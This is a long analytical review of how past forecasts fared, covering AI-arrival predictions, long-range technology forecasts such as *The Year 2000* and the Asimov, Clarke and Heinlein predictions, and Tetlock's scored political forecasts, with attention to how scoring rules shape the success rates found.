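These rules can strongly affect the result. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 has its midpoint in 2017, 24 years after he wrote. His "within thirty years" gives an interval of 30 years if it names a deadline, but 15, the midpoint, if it describes a range that starts immediately. Armstrong had to make judgement calls about such phrases, so the same essay could easily have fallen inside or outside any cluster he found.

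Armstrong and Sotala found a cluster of predictions that AI was about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Together that is 36 percent, a large share for a ten-year band. But nearly two thirds of the predictions fall outside it, so the saying that AI is always twenty years away is an exaggeration. The experts' predictions also often differed by fifty years or more. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer that interval.

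Armstrong and Sotala had expected the predictions to be poor. Psychologists have found that expert judgement works best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and someone who predicts when AI will arrive may wait decades to find out if they were right. They also distinguish "grind", steady work of a known kind, from insight. People estimate the length of ordinary projects reasonably well, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Many forecasters in the collection assumed that AI would follow once computers reached some level of power, which treats AI as pure grind. They often gave no argument that new insights were unnecessary.

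### Experts, non-experts and failed predictions

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. The study had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" instead of on a model or an argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in his own *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

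Armstrong then compared four groups of predictors. Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, stood out as optimistic. The first two columns of figures below are his. The medians come from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which reanalyzes an edited version of the same data.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
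|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups clearly differ, but the difference doesn't show which group knows more. None of the median dates has arrived, and the medians for futurists and others are each based on six people. People who think AGI is close are also more likely to choose a career in it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that this makes the collected dates too early, with an error on the order of decades.

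The study's comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions whose dates had passed, with intervals distributed much like those of the whole collection. They concluded that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. But predictions with shorter intervals can fail sooner, so a set of failed predictions can overrepresent short intervals. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By the end of 2010, without AI, six of the nine predictions have failed. Three of those six are ten-year predictions and only one is a thirty-year prediction, although people made three of each.

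Failed predictions should therefore have shorter intervals than the rest, even if forecasters never change their habits. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that if the intervals are instead the same, newer predictions probably differ from older ones. Comparing older and newer predictions directly is a better test. Predictions from before and after 2000 have similar intervals, and the correlation between the year of a prediction and its interval is weak (0.13). However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they are weak evidence about longer trends.

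All six predictions from before 1980 gave intervals below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time. But when Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers in the 1970s, their median answer was 50 years. The early field's reputation for overconfidence may therefore be due in good part to the few people who made public forecasts.

Reputation is also a poor guide to which forecasters to trust. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compares the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, in which the founders of AI research expected rapid progress, with the criticisms of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher outside the field. Dreyfus was much closer to the truth, although by every reasonable standard at the time the founders should have been more reliable.

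### The Maes-Garreau law

Some people suspect that forecasters choose dates early enough to save them from dying. In a 1993 talk, the computer scientist Pattie Maes compared the years in which forecasters predicted people would be able to copy their minds into computers with the years in which those forecasters would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that the two years matched for each forecaster, but Maes didn't keep the data.

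Kevin Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, named a law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, which states that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's own lifetime. He gathered all the dated predictions of the singularity he could find, and half gave a date before the predictor's death, assuming that everyone lives to 100. That is less than the "most" in the law, and a more realistic lifespan would lower the share or leave it the same.

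Armstrong and Sotala tested the narrower idea that people expect AI at about the time they expect to die. Of the 55 predictors whose lifespans they could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their estimated death. If the idea were right, older people would also predict much shorter intervals. Someone who expects to live to 80 would predict AI in 50 years at age 30, but in 20 years at age 60. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and interval (−0.017).

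These results are strong evidence against the narrower idea but weaker evidence against Kelly's version. Anyone under 55 who predicts AI in 25 years can expect to live to see it, so a general habit of saying "25 years" would look like wishful thinking in most predictors, even if it had another cause. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* also notes that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone's life. The law may hold better for mind copying or the singularity, where the wish to survive gives people a stronger motive.

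### What the collection leaves out

The dates come from people who chose to speak in public, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. The way predictions are recorded can add to this bias. Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the collection counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and estimates that publication biases move the median date earlier by less than a decade.

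AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and other doubtful entries, added some missing predictions, and ended up with 65. It recorded both the earliest year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not and the latest year by which it implied that AI was less likely than not. The medians were 2037 and 2033 respectively, compared with 2030 for Armstrong's single dates. These differences are small next to the disagreements among the predictors. The 65 entries are also a small share of all public predictions. AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 by 2018, including survey answers, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

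A more serious problem is that the predictors gave dates for different events. *Update on all the AI predictions* (Grace, 2015) found that "human-level AI" could mean a nearly perfect replica of a person, or software that does a person's work for less money without resembling a person. Some people required the AI to match human abilities at a human's cost, and others allowed any cost. Two people who expected the same future could therefore give dates decades apart. A forecast of an intelligence explosion also depends on whether a date refers to human-level AI or superintelligence.

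Most of the predictions also lack probabilities. As AI Impacts notes, one person may predict the year when AI becomes more likely than not, while another predicts the year when it seems almost certain. We therefore can't calculate Brier scores for the collection or check its calibration, even for the dates that have passed. Grace looked for the reasoning behind the predictions and found little, so she guessed that most were close to gut reactions. She still expected them to be somewhat informative.

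### Why the interval proves so little

If forecasters measure progress towards a fixed goal, the interval between the forecast and the predicted date should shrink by about one year every year. Good allowed 35 years in 1965, and Vinge allowed 30 in 1993, only five fewer after 28 years. Their arguments differed, but a pattern like this suggests that the dates depend on something other than progress. Armstrong and Sotala mention one popular explanation, that an interval of 15 to 25 years is short enough to make a forecaster's work seem relevant but long enough that the forecaster's career will end before the prediction can be tested. AI Impacts considers the evidence for this motive weak.

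A constant interval can also be reasonable. Suppose AI has a 3 percent chance of arriving in any given year, because it depends on a discovery that could come at any time. The median date is then always about 23 years away, and a forecaster can correctly say so every year until AI arrives. Even so, there is about a 16 percent chance that AI will not arrive within sixty years.

Such a forecaster should not just say "in 23 years", however, because that leaves out nearly all of the uncertainty. On the same assumption, there is a one in four chance that AI arrives within about 9 years and a one in four chance that it takes more than 45. The defence also doesn't work for Vinge, because he relied on a hardware trend, and the predicted time left until a trend reaches its target should shrink as the years pass.

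If people choose the interval out of habit, their dates are not evidence of when AI will arrive, and it could come earlier or later than they predict. The many years without superintelligence are some evidence that it is hard to build, and that anyone who thought in 1965 that the yearly chance was high was wrong. But they are weak evidence about the next few years, because researchers in 2026 have far more computing power and money than researchers had in 1975.

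Armstrong and Sotala recommended greatly increasing the uncertainty of any predicted date. This gives more probability to early dates as well as late ones, although people often take it as advice to expect AI later. For example, someone who moves from "2050, give or take five years" to "2050, give or take 25" has to take 2030 seriously.

Forecasters can get feedback sooner if they also predict steps along the way. *2025 in AI predictions* checks several short-range forecasts. One person expected an AI to score 75 percent by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of academic questions, but the highest score listed was 37.2 percent. Such a miss reveals overconfidence within a year, whereas Good's forecast took 35 years to fail. A forecaster who does well on such questions may still be wrong about superintelligence, as the gap between chess and general intelligence showed,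 but other people can at least examine the forecaster's record.

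## How past long-range technology forecasts turned out

Few predictions of superintelligence can be scored yet, but decades of forecasts about other technologies, such as satellites, vaccines and undersea colonies, include many whose predicted dates have passed. Several researchers have counted how many such forecasts came true, and the success rates they found range from 3 percent to 76 percent. Much of the difference comes from how people chose, worded and scored the forecasts, rather than from how much the forecasters knew.

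### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation Kahn had co-founded, published *The Year 2000*. The book drew on five years of the institute's work and became one of the most respected in professional futurism. It listed 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely in the last third of the twentieth century.

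Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked how accurate the forecasts on the list were. Eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds separately rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 something that might still happen, 4 a plain error, and 5 "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. Under this demanding rule, a forecast with seven ratings of 2 and one of 3 fails. About 45 percent of the forecasts passed, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

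Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields, and the highest and lowest ratings suggest how much the subject mattered. Three of the four best-rated forecasts were about computing or communications: cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The fourth was about the many uses of lasers. The four worst-rated forecasts were about human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

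Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, found a similar pattern in the Hudson Institute's forecasts. Someone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change forward would have greatly overestimated later change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life, and underestimated it only in electronics.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, that they gave each innovation only a "great likelihood" of perhaps 65 to 90 percent. He rejects it because they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and would have bet on those at odds of up to five to one, or 83 percent. They must therefore have given the first 100 a higher probability than that.

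A forecaster who gave 90 percent to each of 100 events, of which 45 happened, would have a Brier score of about 0.45. One who said 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, and even one who said 65 percent, the bottom of the milder range, would have scored 0.29.

Forecasters whose probabilities are badly calibrated may still be able to tell likely inventions from unlikely ones. The book also lists ten radical possibilities that Kahn and Wiener didn't expect by 2000. If 45 percent of the first list came true, but only a few of the 25 and none of the ten, then they had this ability and merely set all their probabilities too high. The 45 percent figure covers only the first list, so it doesn't show whether they did.

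### Asking experts in rounds

Three years before *The Year 2000*, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published a long-range forecasting study at RAND, a research organisation that grew out of work for the US Air Force. They used the Delphi method, in which organisers question a group of experts several times without revealing who gave which answer. After each round, the experts see a summary of the answers, often with the reasons for the unusual ones, and can revise their own.

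Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to sway the others. One reason to want this is that the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong found that experts' joint judgements are markedly less accurate than the average of their separate judgements. But repeated rounds can't correct an error that everyone shares. If all the experts overestimate how fast space travel will develop, more rounds will only bring their estimates closer to a date that is too early.

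Gordon and Helmer's forecasts did badly in the largest later check. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) examined forecasts made at least ten years ahead in 16 documents from the 1960s to 2000, including the RAND report and *The Year 2000*. Open Philanthropy chose the documents and paid for the study. Mullins and her team found 761 forecasts clear enough to assess and could establish the outcomes of 435.

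A forecast counted as a success if the predicted date was off by no more than 30 percent of the time between making the forecast and that date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a span of years, the event had to fall within it. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35 percent. *The Year 2000* had 12 successes out of 32, and Gordon and Helmer had 11 out of 61.

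Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21 percent of the time and concluded that every forecasting method in the sample was better than guessing. The data don't support this for expert judgement, the method behind nearly all of Gordon and Helmer's forecasts, because its success rate was only 17 percent after she removed extreme errors. She tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing. Expert judgement was not, but that result doesn't show it was better.

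Mullins's finding that accuracy did not depend on the forecast range is also doubtful. The success rate was 34 percent for ten-year forecasts and 36 percent for those of more than twenty years. But a ten-year forecast could miss by only three years and still count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast could miss by nine. By her own figures, a random guess had a 12 percent chance of success for a range of ten years and a 32 percent chance for thirty. Ten-year forecasts therefore succeeded nearly three times as often as guesses, but the longest forecasts did hardly any better. The comparison is rough, since there were only 47 ten-year forecasts and some forecasts had their own date spans. It fits an earlier study by the same company of 300 technology forecasts, the basis of a 2013 paper by Fye and colleagues, in which forecasts of more than ten years were less accurate than shorter ones.

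Mullins also reports that forecasters were as likely to give a date too late as too early. She could calculate this only for events that had happened, which left out 187 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis. Some of these were predictions that a condition would still hold in a certain year, which can't be early or late. The rest were forecasts of events that still hadn't happened when her team checked, so their dates were all too early. Including this second group would show that forecasters tend to expect things too soon.

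The sample probably contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. One document supplied 76 of the forecasts, and forecasters who share an assumption tend to be wrong together, so their errors are closer to one mistake than to many separate ones. For example, Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002) reports that many of the major American energy studies of the previous fifty years overestimated how much energy the country would use by 2000.

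### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, examines predictions by the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. People who discuss old predictions often pick forecasters who are famous for having been right, and Karnofsky avoided this by choosing writers who were famous for their stories. The three also made many predictions in essays and interviews, and Karnofsky asked the research firm Arb Research to score these and ignore the fiction.

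Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and searched them for predictions. Contractors marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Most had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Among predictions made thirty or more years ahead, Asimov was right 44 percent of the time, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 32 percent.

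These rates exclude ambiguous predictions. Asimov made 23 correct predictions, 29 incorrect and 14 ambiguous, so his success rate would be 35 percent if the ambiguous ones all counted as wrong and 56 percent if they all counted as right.

The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty, meaning how far it went beyond what people expected at the time. On the difficult predictions, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein only 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their telephone screens to study documents and photographs. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground.

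Readers can dispute many of the scores. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this as incorrect, a score that a commenter on the LessWrong version of Karnofsky's essay called debatable. Astronauts walked on the Moon in 1969, so Heinlein was right unless he meant trips that ordinary people could take. The technology site Gizmodo said that even Asimov's "accurate" predictions for 2014 are open to interpretation, and that people's verdicts probably depend on whether they are fans.

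| Forecasts | Number scored | Forecast range | Rule for success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list, scored by Albright | 100 | Up to 33 years | Judges' average rating is 2 or lower | About 45% |
| *The Year 2000*, scored by Mullins | 32 | 10 years or more | Event occurs within 30% of the range | 38% |
| Gordon and Helmer, scored by Mullins | 61 | 10 years or more | Event occurs within 30% of the range | 18% |
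| All 16 documents, scored by Mullins | 435 | 10 years or more | Event occurs within 30% of the range | 35% |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, scored by Arb | 389 | 30 years or more | Scorer's judgement, leaving out ambiguous cases | 44% |

### Trying to score two forecasts

An example from Open Philanthropy's review of long-range forecasts, which Muehlhauser also wrote, shows that whether a forecast came true can depend on how its wording is interpreted. In their report, Gordon and Helmer forecast that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. Muehlhauser suggests three things this could mean. The forecast was false if it meant one vaccine against all these diseases, but true if it meant that health services would widely deliver vaccines against several common ones. It was also true if it meant a single vaccine against several diseases, but doctors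 were already giving children a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in 1964.

Mullins's timing rule makes a fourth verdict possible, because a forecast that was true in 2000 could still count as a failure. The rule goes by when an event *first* occurred, and she notes that vaccines against individual viruses and bacteria had been generally available since the early 1900s, far outside the permitted years around 2000.

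Something similar apparently happened to another forecast in the report, which said that by 1984 the military would be using a light, rocket-type weapon that one person could carry. The bazooka, which fits that description, dates from 1942. Mullins's list of extreme errors includes a 1964 forecast for 1984 that came true in 1942, which she scored as a failure, off by 42 years. Her researchers suspected that they had misunderstood such forecasts. That seems likely, since military experts in 1964 had surely heard of the bazooka.

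The other example comes from a 1975 NASA study. Its forecasters expected that by 2000 the agency's tracking and data relay satellites, which pass signals between spacecraft and the ground, would handle data at gigabit rates (a gigabit is 1,000 megabits). Mullins's team found a rate of 300 megabits per second, and no announced increase even for the satellite NASA launched in 2017. The forecast failed, and the team recorded that judging it required no interpretation.

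Even this failed forecast was partly right, since NASA did build the network and it was carrying nearly a third of the predicted minimum. The forecast would have been useful to someone who wanted to know whether spacecraft would have a relay network in 2000, but it would have misled an engineer designing an instrument that needed a gigabit per second.

Precise forecasts are more likely to be judged wrong than vague ones. If the NASA study had predicted "high-speed data relay", a judge would probably have counted the prediction as a success. Vague forecasts with lenient judges can therefore have a higher success rate than precise ones, even if the people who made them knew less.

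### Muehlhauser's seven obstacles

Muehlhauser wanted to know how far Open Philanthropy could rely on forecasts of ten years or more when it makes grants. He looked at the studies by Albright and by Fye and colleagues, and at one by Kott and Perconti (2018) on military technology 20 to 30 years ahead. He found that they all shared many of the same limitations. Open Philanthropy then commissioned Mullins's study as a follow-up to the one by Fye and colleagues. Muehlhauser knew in advance that it would have several of the same limitations, because it was modelled on the earlier study, and he discovered more once it was finished. He advised against drawing major conclusions from it. He lists seven reasons why it is hard to learn from past forecasts:

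1. Many forecasts are too imprecise to judge. Another one from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without a standard of reliability.
2. Even when a forecast is precise, the facts needed to check it may be hard to find. A 1980 study predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but Mullins's two sources had no figures for exactly that year, and it is not obvious what counts as one city.
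3. Forecasters seldom give probabilities. Mullins had to treat "will", "should", "likely" and "probably" as the same prediction.
4. There is usually no baseline. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 about Kahn and Wiener's innovations, so we can't tell which ones were obvious at the time.
5. Forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate. Muehlhauser found no sign that anyone connected with the most prominent studies ever went back to check them.
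6. The studies can't show why some forecasts did better than others. Nearly all the expert-judgement forecasts in Mullins's sample come from Gordon and Helmer, so their poor results could be due to the method, the particular experts or the questions.
7. Past forecasts may differ too much from the ones people now want to make.

The fourth obstacle undermines the success rates in the table the most. Suppose a forecaster picks 20 items from a list of 100 possible inventions, 10 of which will happen. If 8 of her picks come true, her success rate is only 40 percent, but picking at random would have given her 2 on average. Another forecaster picks 20 items from a list of 100, 80 of which will happen, and 14 come true. His success rate is 70 percent, but picking at random would have given him 16 on average. Nobody knows how many of the innovations that people seriously discussed in 1967 came about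 by 2000, so we can't tell which forecaster Kahn and Wiener resemble.

More careful forecasting could remove the first five obstacles, as Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts largely did. The seventh is harder to remove for superintelligence because there is no earlier case to compare it with.

### Whether the record is "fine"

Karnofsky's essay responds to people who dismiss AI forecasts on the grounds that predictions about the distant future are always wrong. He thinks Asimov's record looks impressive, Clarke's looks solid and Heinlein's looks bad, and says the three together could be called mediocre but not hopeless. He notes that people often get 40 to 50 percent of their interesting predictions right, and that they look foolish mainly because they express too much confidence. He also cites two other studies with success rates of 76 and 37 percent, but says such numbers mean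 little without a sense of how hard the predictions were.

The programmer Dan Luu came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them himself, and scored their predictions as written. Only three had made enough checkable predictions for him to calculate an accuracy rate. The business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10 percent, Kurzweil 7 percent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent. The others' predictions were mostly too vague or too far ahead to check.

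Luu found that these futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth or quantum physics, to everything, with little knowledge of the subjects they were predicting. They also seldom examined their mistakes. Luu points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 percent right can build a reputation by advertising the 20 successes.

Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they used different evidence. They mostly assessed different people, and science fiction writers may have been better forecasters than professional futurists. Only Kurzweil appears in both assessments, and they used different lists of his predictions. Karnofsky relied on two reviews of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. In the first, which covered predictions for 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. In the second, which covered predictions for 2019,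 false and weakly false predictions outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. Luu scored a Wikipedia list that Kurzweil's admirers had cited as showing 86 percent accuracy. Independent judges could settle this part of the dispute by scoring one list under both sets of rules.

One list of predictions was scored at both 86 percent and 7 percent because the scorers used different standards. Luu thinks a prediction that is only "weakly true" is false as written, and that counting it as true inflates the record. He gives the software engineer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9, or 50 percent, for a set of predictions made in 2004, but says Yegge would get between 7 and 8 if he received credit for being roughly right, as futurists often do. The strict standard is better for measuring whether people can forecast particular facts, but the lenient one is reasonable for someone who only wants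 to know the general direction of change, provided that judges apply it to everybody.

Karnofsky and Luu also use the record for different purposes. Karnofsky argues that even a record like Heinlein's would not justify ignoring forecasts of very advanced AI. This is plausible when the forecast is of a possible catastrophe, because a one in ten chance of catastrophe is worth preparing for, but that chance wouldn't justify planning around a particular date. Luu asks which forecasting methods deserve trust, and a forecaster can be worth listening to without having a trustworthy method.

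Karnofsky expects today's AI forecasts to be better than the science fiction writers' because today's forecasters have spent thousands of hours on them, weighed counterarguments, stated probabilities and practised calibration. Luu replies that stating probabilities doesn't help much if people add them to the same kind of reasoning that failed before. *The Year 2000* somewhat supports Luu. It drew on five years of an institute's work, but its success rate of about 45 percent almost matches Asimov's in magazine articles and interviews. The comparison is only suggestive, because its predictions were different from Asimov's and may have been harder.

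Luu attributes successful forecasts to deep knowledge of the subject. His examples are Yegge and the Microsoft executives of the 1990s, who foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software. This evidence is weaker than his evidence about the futurists. He chose the successful forecasters from memory, which he admits may bias the result, and Yegge was mostly predicting only five to ten years ahead. Gordon and Helmer also consulted experts, yet their forecasts were among the least successful in Mullins's sample. Knowing a field well may help people predict its direction over a few years, but not what will exist in thirty.

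The economist Bryan Caplan, another of Luu's successful forecasters, has won all 23 of the bets he reports, mainly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. Luu notes that this method can never predict a big change until the change is already very likely. Caplan's method would have beaten nearly every futurist on the Wikipedia list, but it would give no early warning of an intelligence explosion.

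### From devices to societies

Most of these forecasts are about whether and when a particular device or technique will exist, so they are mainly relevant to predicting the date of an intelligence explosion. The studies don't score how quickly a new technology goes from its first working version to vastly better ones, which would be relevant to the explosion's speed. The record also can't help predict what superintelligent systems would choose, because technologies such as lasers and satellites have no goals.

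The better results in computing support forecasts about AI only to the extent that those forecasts resemble the ones that came true. To predict that businesses would use computers everywhere, Kahn and Wiener only had to expect existing machines to get cheaper and spread. Human hibernation needed a discovery that nobody has made. Superintelligence falls between the two, because developers already have methods that keep producing more capable systems, but nobody knows whether these methods will be enough to reach it.

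A few of the studies do contain forecasts about society. Arb separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting the first group from each writer's total gives the results for the second:

| Writer | What technology can do | Its interaction with economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 correct (73%) | 12 of 37 correct (32%) |
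| Clarke | 85 of 167 correct (51%) | 44 of 110 correct (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 correct (41%) | 5 of 26 correct (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 correct (51%) | 61 of 173 correct (35%) |

All three writers predicted the technology more accurately than what people would do with it. One kind of prediction may have been harder than the other, and Asimov's 73 percent rests on only 15 predictions. But the result makes sense, because a device's effects depend on prices, laws, habits and rival devices as well as on whether it works. For example, Dixon was roughly right in 1998 that telephone lines would get much cheaper. He concluded that homes would have many lines by 2005, although he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly.

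Kay wrote that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible by 1998, "but we don't want them". A forecaster who knew only what engineers could build would have wrongly predicted that such stores would be widely adopted.

An intelligence explosion could make some overdue forecasts come true quickly. Albright's judges could give a 3 to an innovation that hadn't happened yet but still might, and some of those innovations may only need more research. If machines did decades of research in a few years, a list of physically possible technologies would be more useful than a list of expected dates. But forecasters would still need to know which of those technologies anyone wanted. In the past they had to guess what people would want, but after superintelligence they might have to guess the machines' goals, which no technology forecaster has yet had to do.

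## Scored forecasts of world politics over five to twenty-five years

Researchers who score old technology forecasts have to work out, decades later, what the forecasters meant and how confident they were. In a prospective study, researchers settle both in advance by fixing the questions and possible answers and asking forecasters for probabilities. Nobody can then pick out only the forecasts that came true or reinterpret the wording to fit what happened. However, a study of 25-year forecasts takes at least 25 years. Philip Tetlock held his first forecasting tournament in 1984, according to Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future*, and the 25-year forecasts he collected in 1988 and 1997 have now come due.

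### What *Expert Political Judgment* found

Tetlock published his main results in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts over 20 years, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), a magazine article. Each expert answered questions about four countries, two inside their speciality and two outside it. Most questions had three possible answers that covered every outcome without overlapping. For example, experts estimated how likely economic growth was to speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years.

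*The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* describes the experts as "horrific forecasters" over both short and long ranges. They were overconfident, since 15 percent of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened. Many people believe Tetlock's book showed that expert accuracy falls to chance at five years. He encouraged this belief by writing in a later book, with Dan Gardner, that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out".

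Muehlhauser checked the figures for Open Philanthropy and found a smaller decline than he had assumed. The 2005 book compares forecasts of one or two years with longer ones, mostly of three to five years, and gives scores for calibration and discrimination. Using Tetlock's explanation of the scores, we can convert them roughly as follows:

| Forecasts | Average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
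|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

The experts predicted little of the variation at any range, though a random guesser would have predicted none. Their discrimination at three to five years was still nearly four fifths of what it was at one or two. Non-experts hardly got worse at the longer range, and their calibration slightly improved.

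The book couldn't show how accurate longer-range forecasts were, because few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones had come due by 2005. Tetlock and colleagues have since written that it contained no data bearing directly on whether forecasting beyond five years is futile. They said its real bad news was that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields or simple base rates (how often such events usually happen) for changes of leader, policy and economic performance. That is discouraging for forecasts of superintelligence, because there is no base rate to use instead of specialists' judgment.

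### Accuracy within a year

Tetlock's next large study, the Good Judgment Project, competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Most of its forecasts were for events only one to six months ahead. The project identified superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier rounds.

Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from an unpublished project report that plots AUC against the time left before a question closed. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly as well as chance, but superforecasters did substantially better and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly at longer ranges, though he says nobody can know from these data.

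Some of the improvement near the deadline comes from having less left to predict, rather than from better foresight. Someone who estimates in January the chance that a president will lose office by the end of December has to consider a year of possible events. On 30 December, the same person already knows what happened during the rest of the year and has to consider only one more day.

Ordinary forecasters were at chance after about a year, while the experts in the 2005 book still had some skill at three to five years. Much of this difference is probably due to the different questions they were asked. Question selection can make accuracy appear to rise with the forecast range. On PredictionBook, a public website where anyone can record a prediction, forecasts made less than a year ahead had an average Brier score of 0.162, while those made more than five years ahead scored 0.140. People had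 probably chosen easier questions for the distant future. Even so, the predicted events happened less often than the forecasters expected, especially at long range. To measure how accuracy declines with range, researchers have to ask the same people about the same events at several ranges.

### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

Tetlock collected such forecasts in a small side project to his main study. He questioned 13 forecasters in 1988, including 4 specialists in nuclear proliferation, and 34 in 1997, including 11 proliferation specialists and 9 specialists in border disputes and secession. The other participants, who were also highly educated, served as generalists for comparison.

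The forecasters gave the probability that each country on a list would officially declare itself a nuclear power, after at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Each of the two lists had 21 entries. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and India only on the first, so the event happened within 25 years in 5 of 42 cases, or 12 percent. In 1997 the forecasters also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Nine of these 40 changes, or 23 percent, happened.

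The forecasters worked under poor conditions, spending about a minute on each country and having to answer in steps of 10 percentage points. Tetlock told them to answer zero if they thought a probability was closer to zero than to 10 percent, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. A forecaster who thought one country had a 4 percent chance and another had a one-in-a-million chance would therefore have answered zero for both.

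Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the AUC for each group in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentaries on the study. "Meliorism" is their name for the view that some long-range forecasting is possible. The table compares the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change, and the other uses the rate of change that later occurred as its forecast for every country, though nobody could have known that rate in advance.

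| Forecasts | AUC, 5 years | AUC, 25 years | Brier score, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation: specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Proliferation: generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Proliferation: actual rate for every country | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Proliferation: no change | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists and generalists | about 0.86 | about 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Borders: actual rate for every case | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
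| Borders: no change | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

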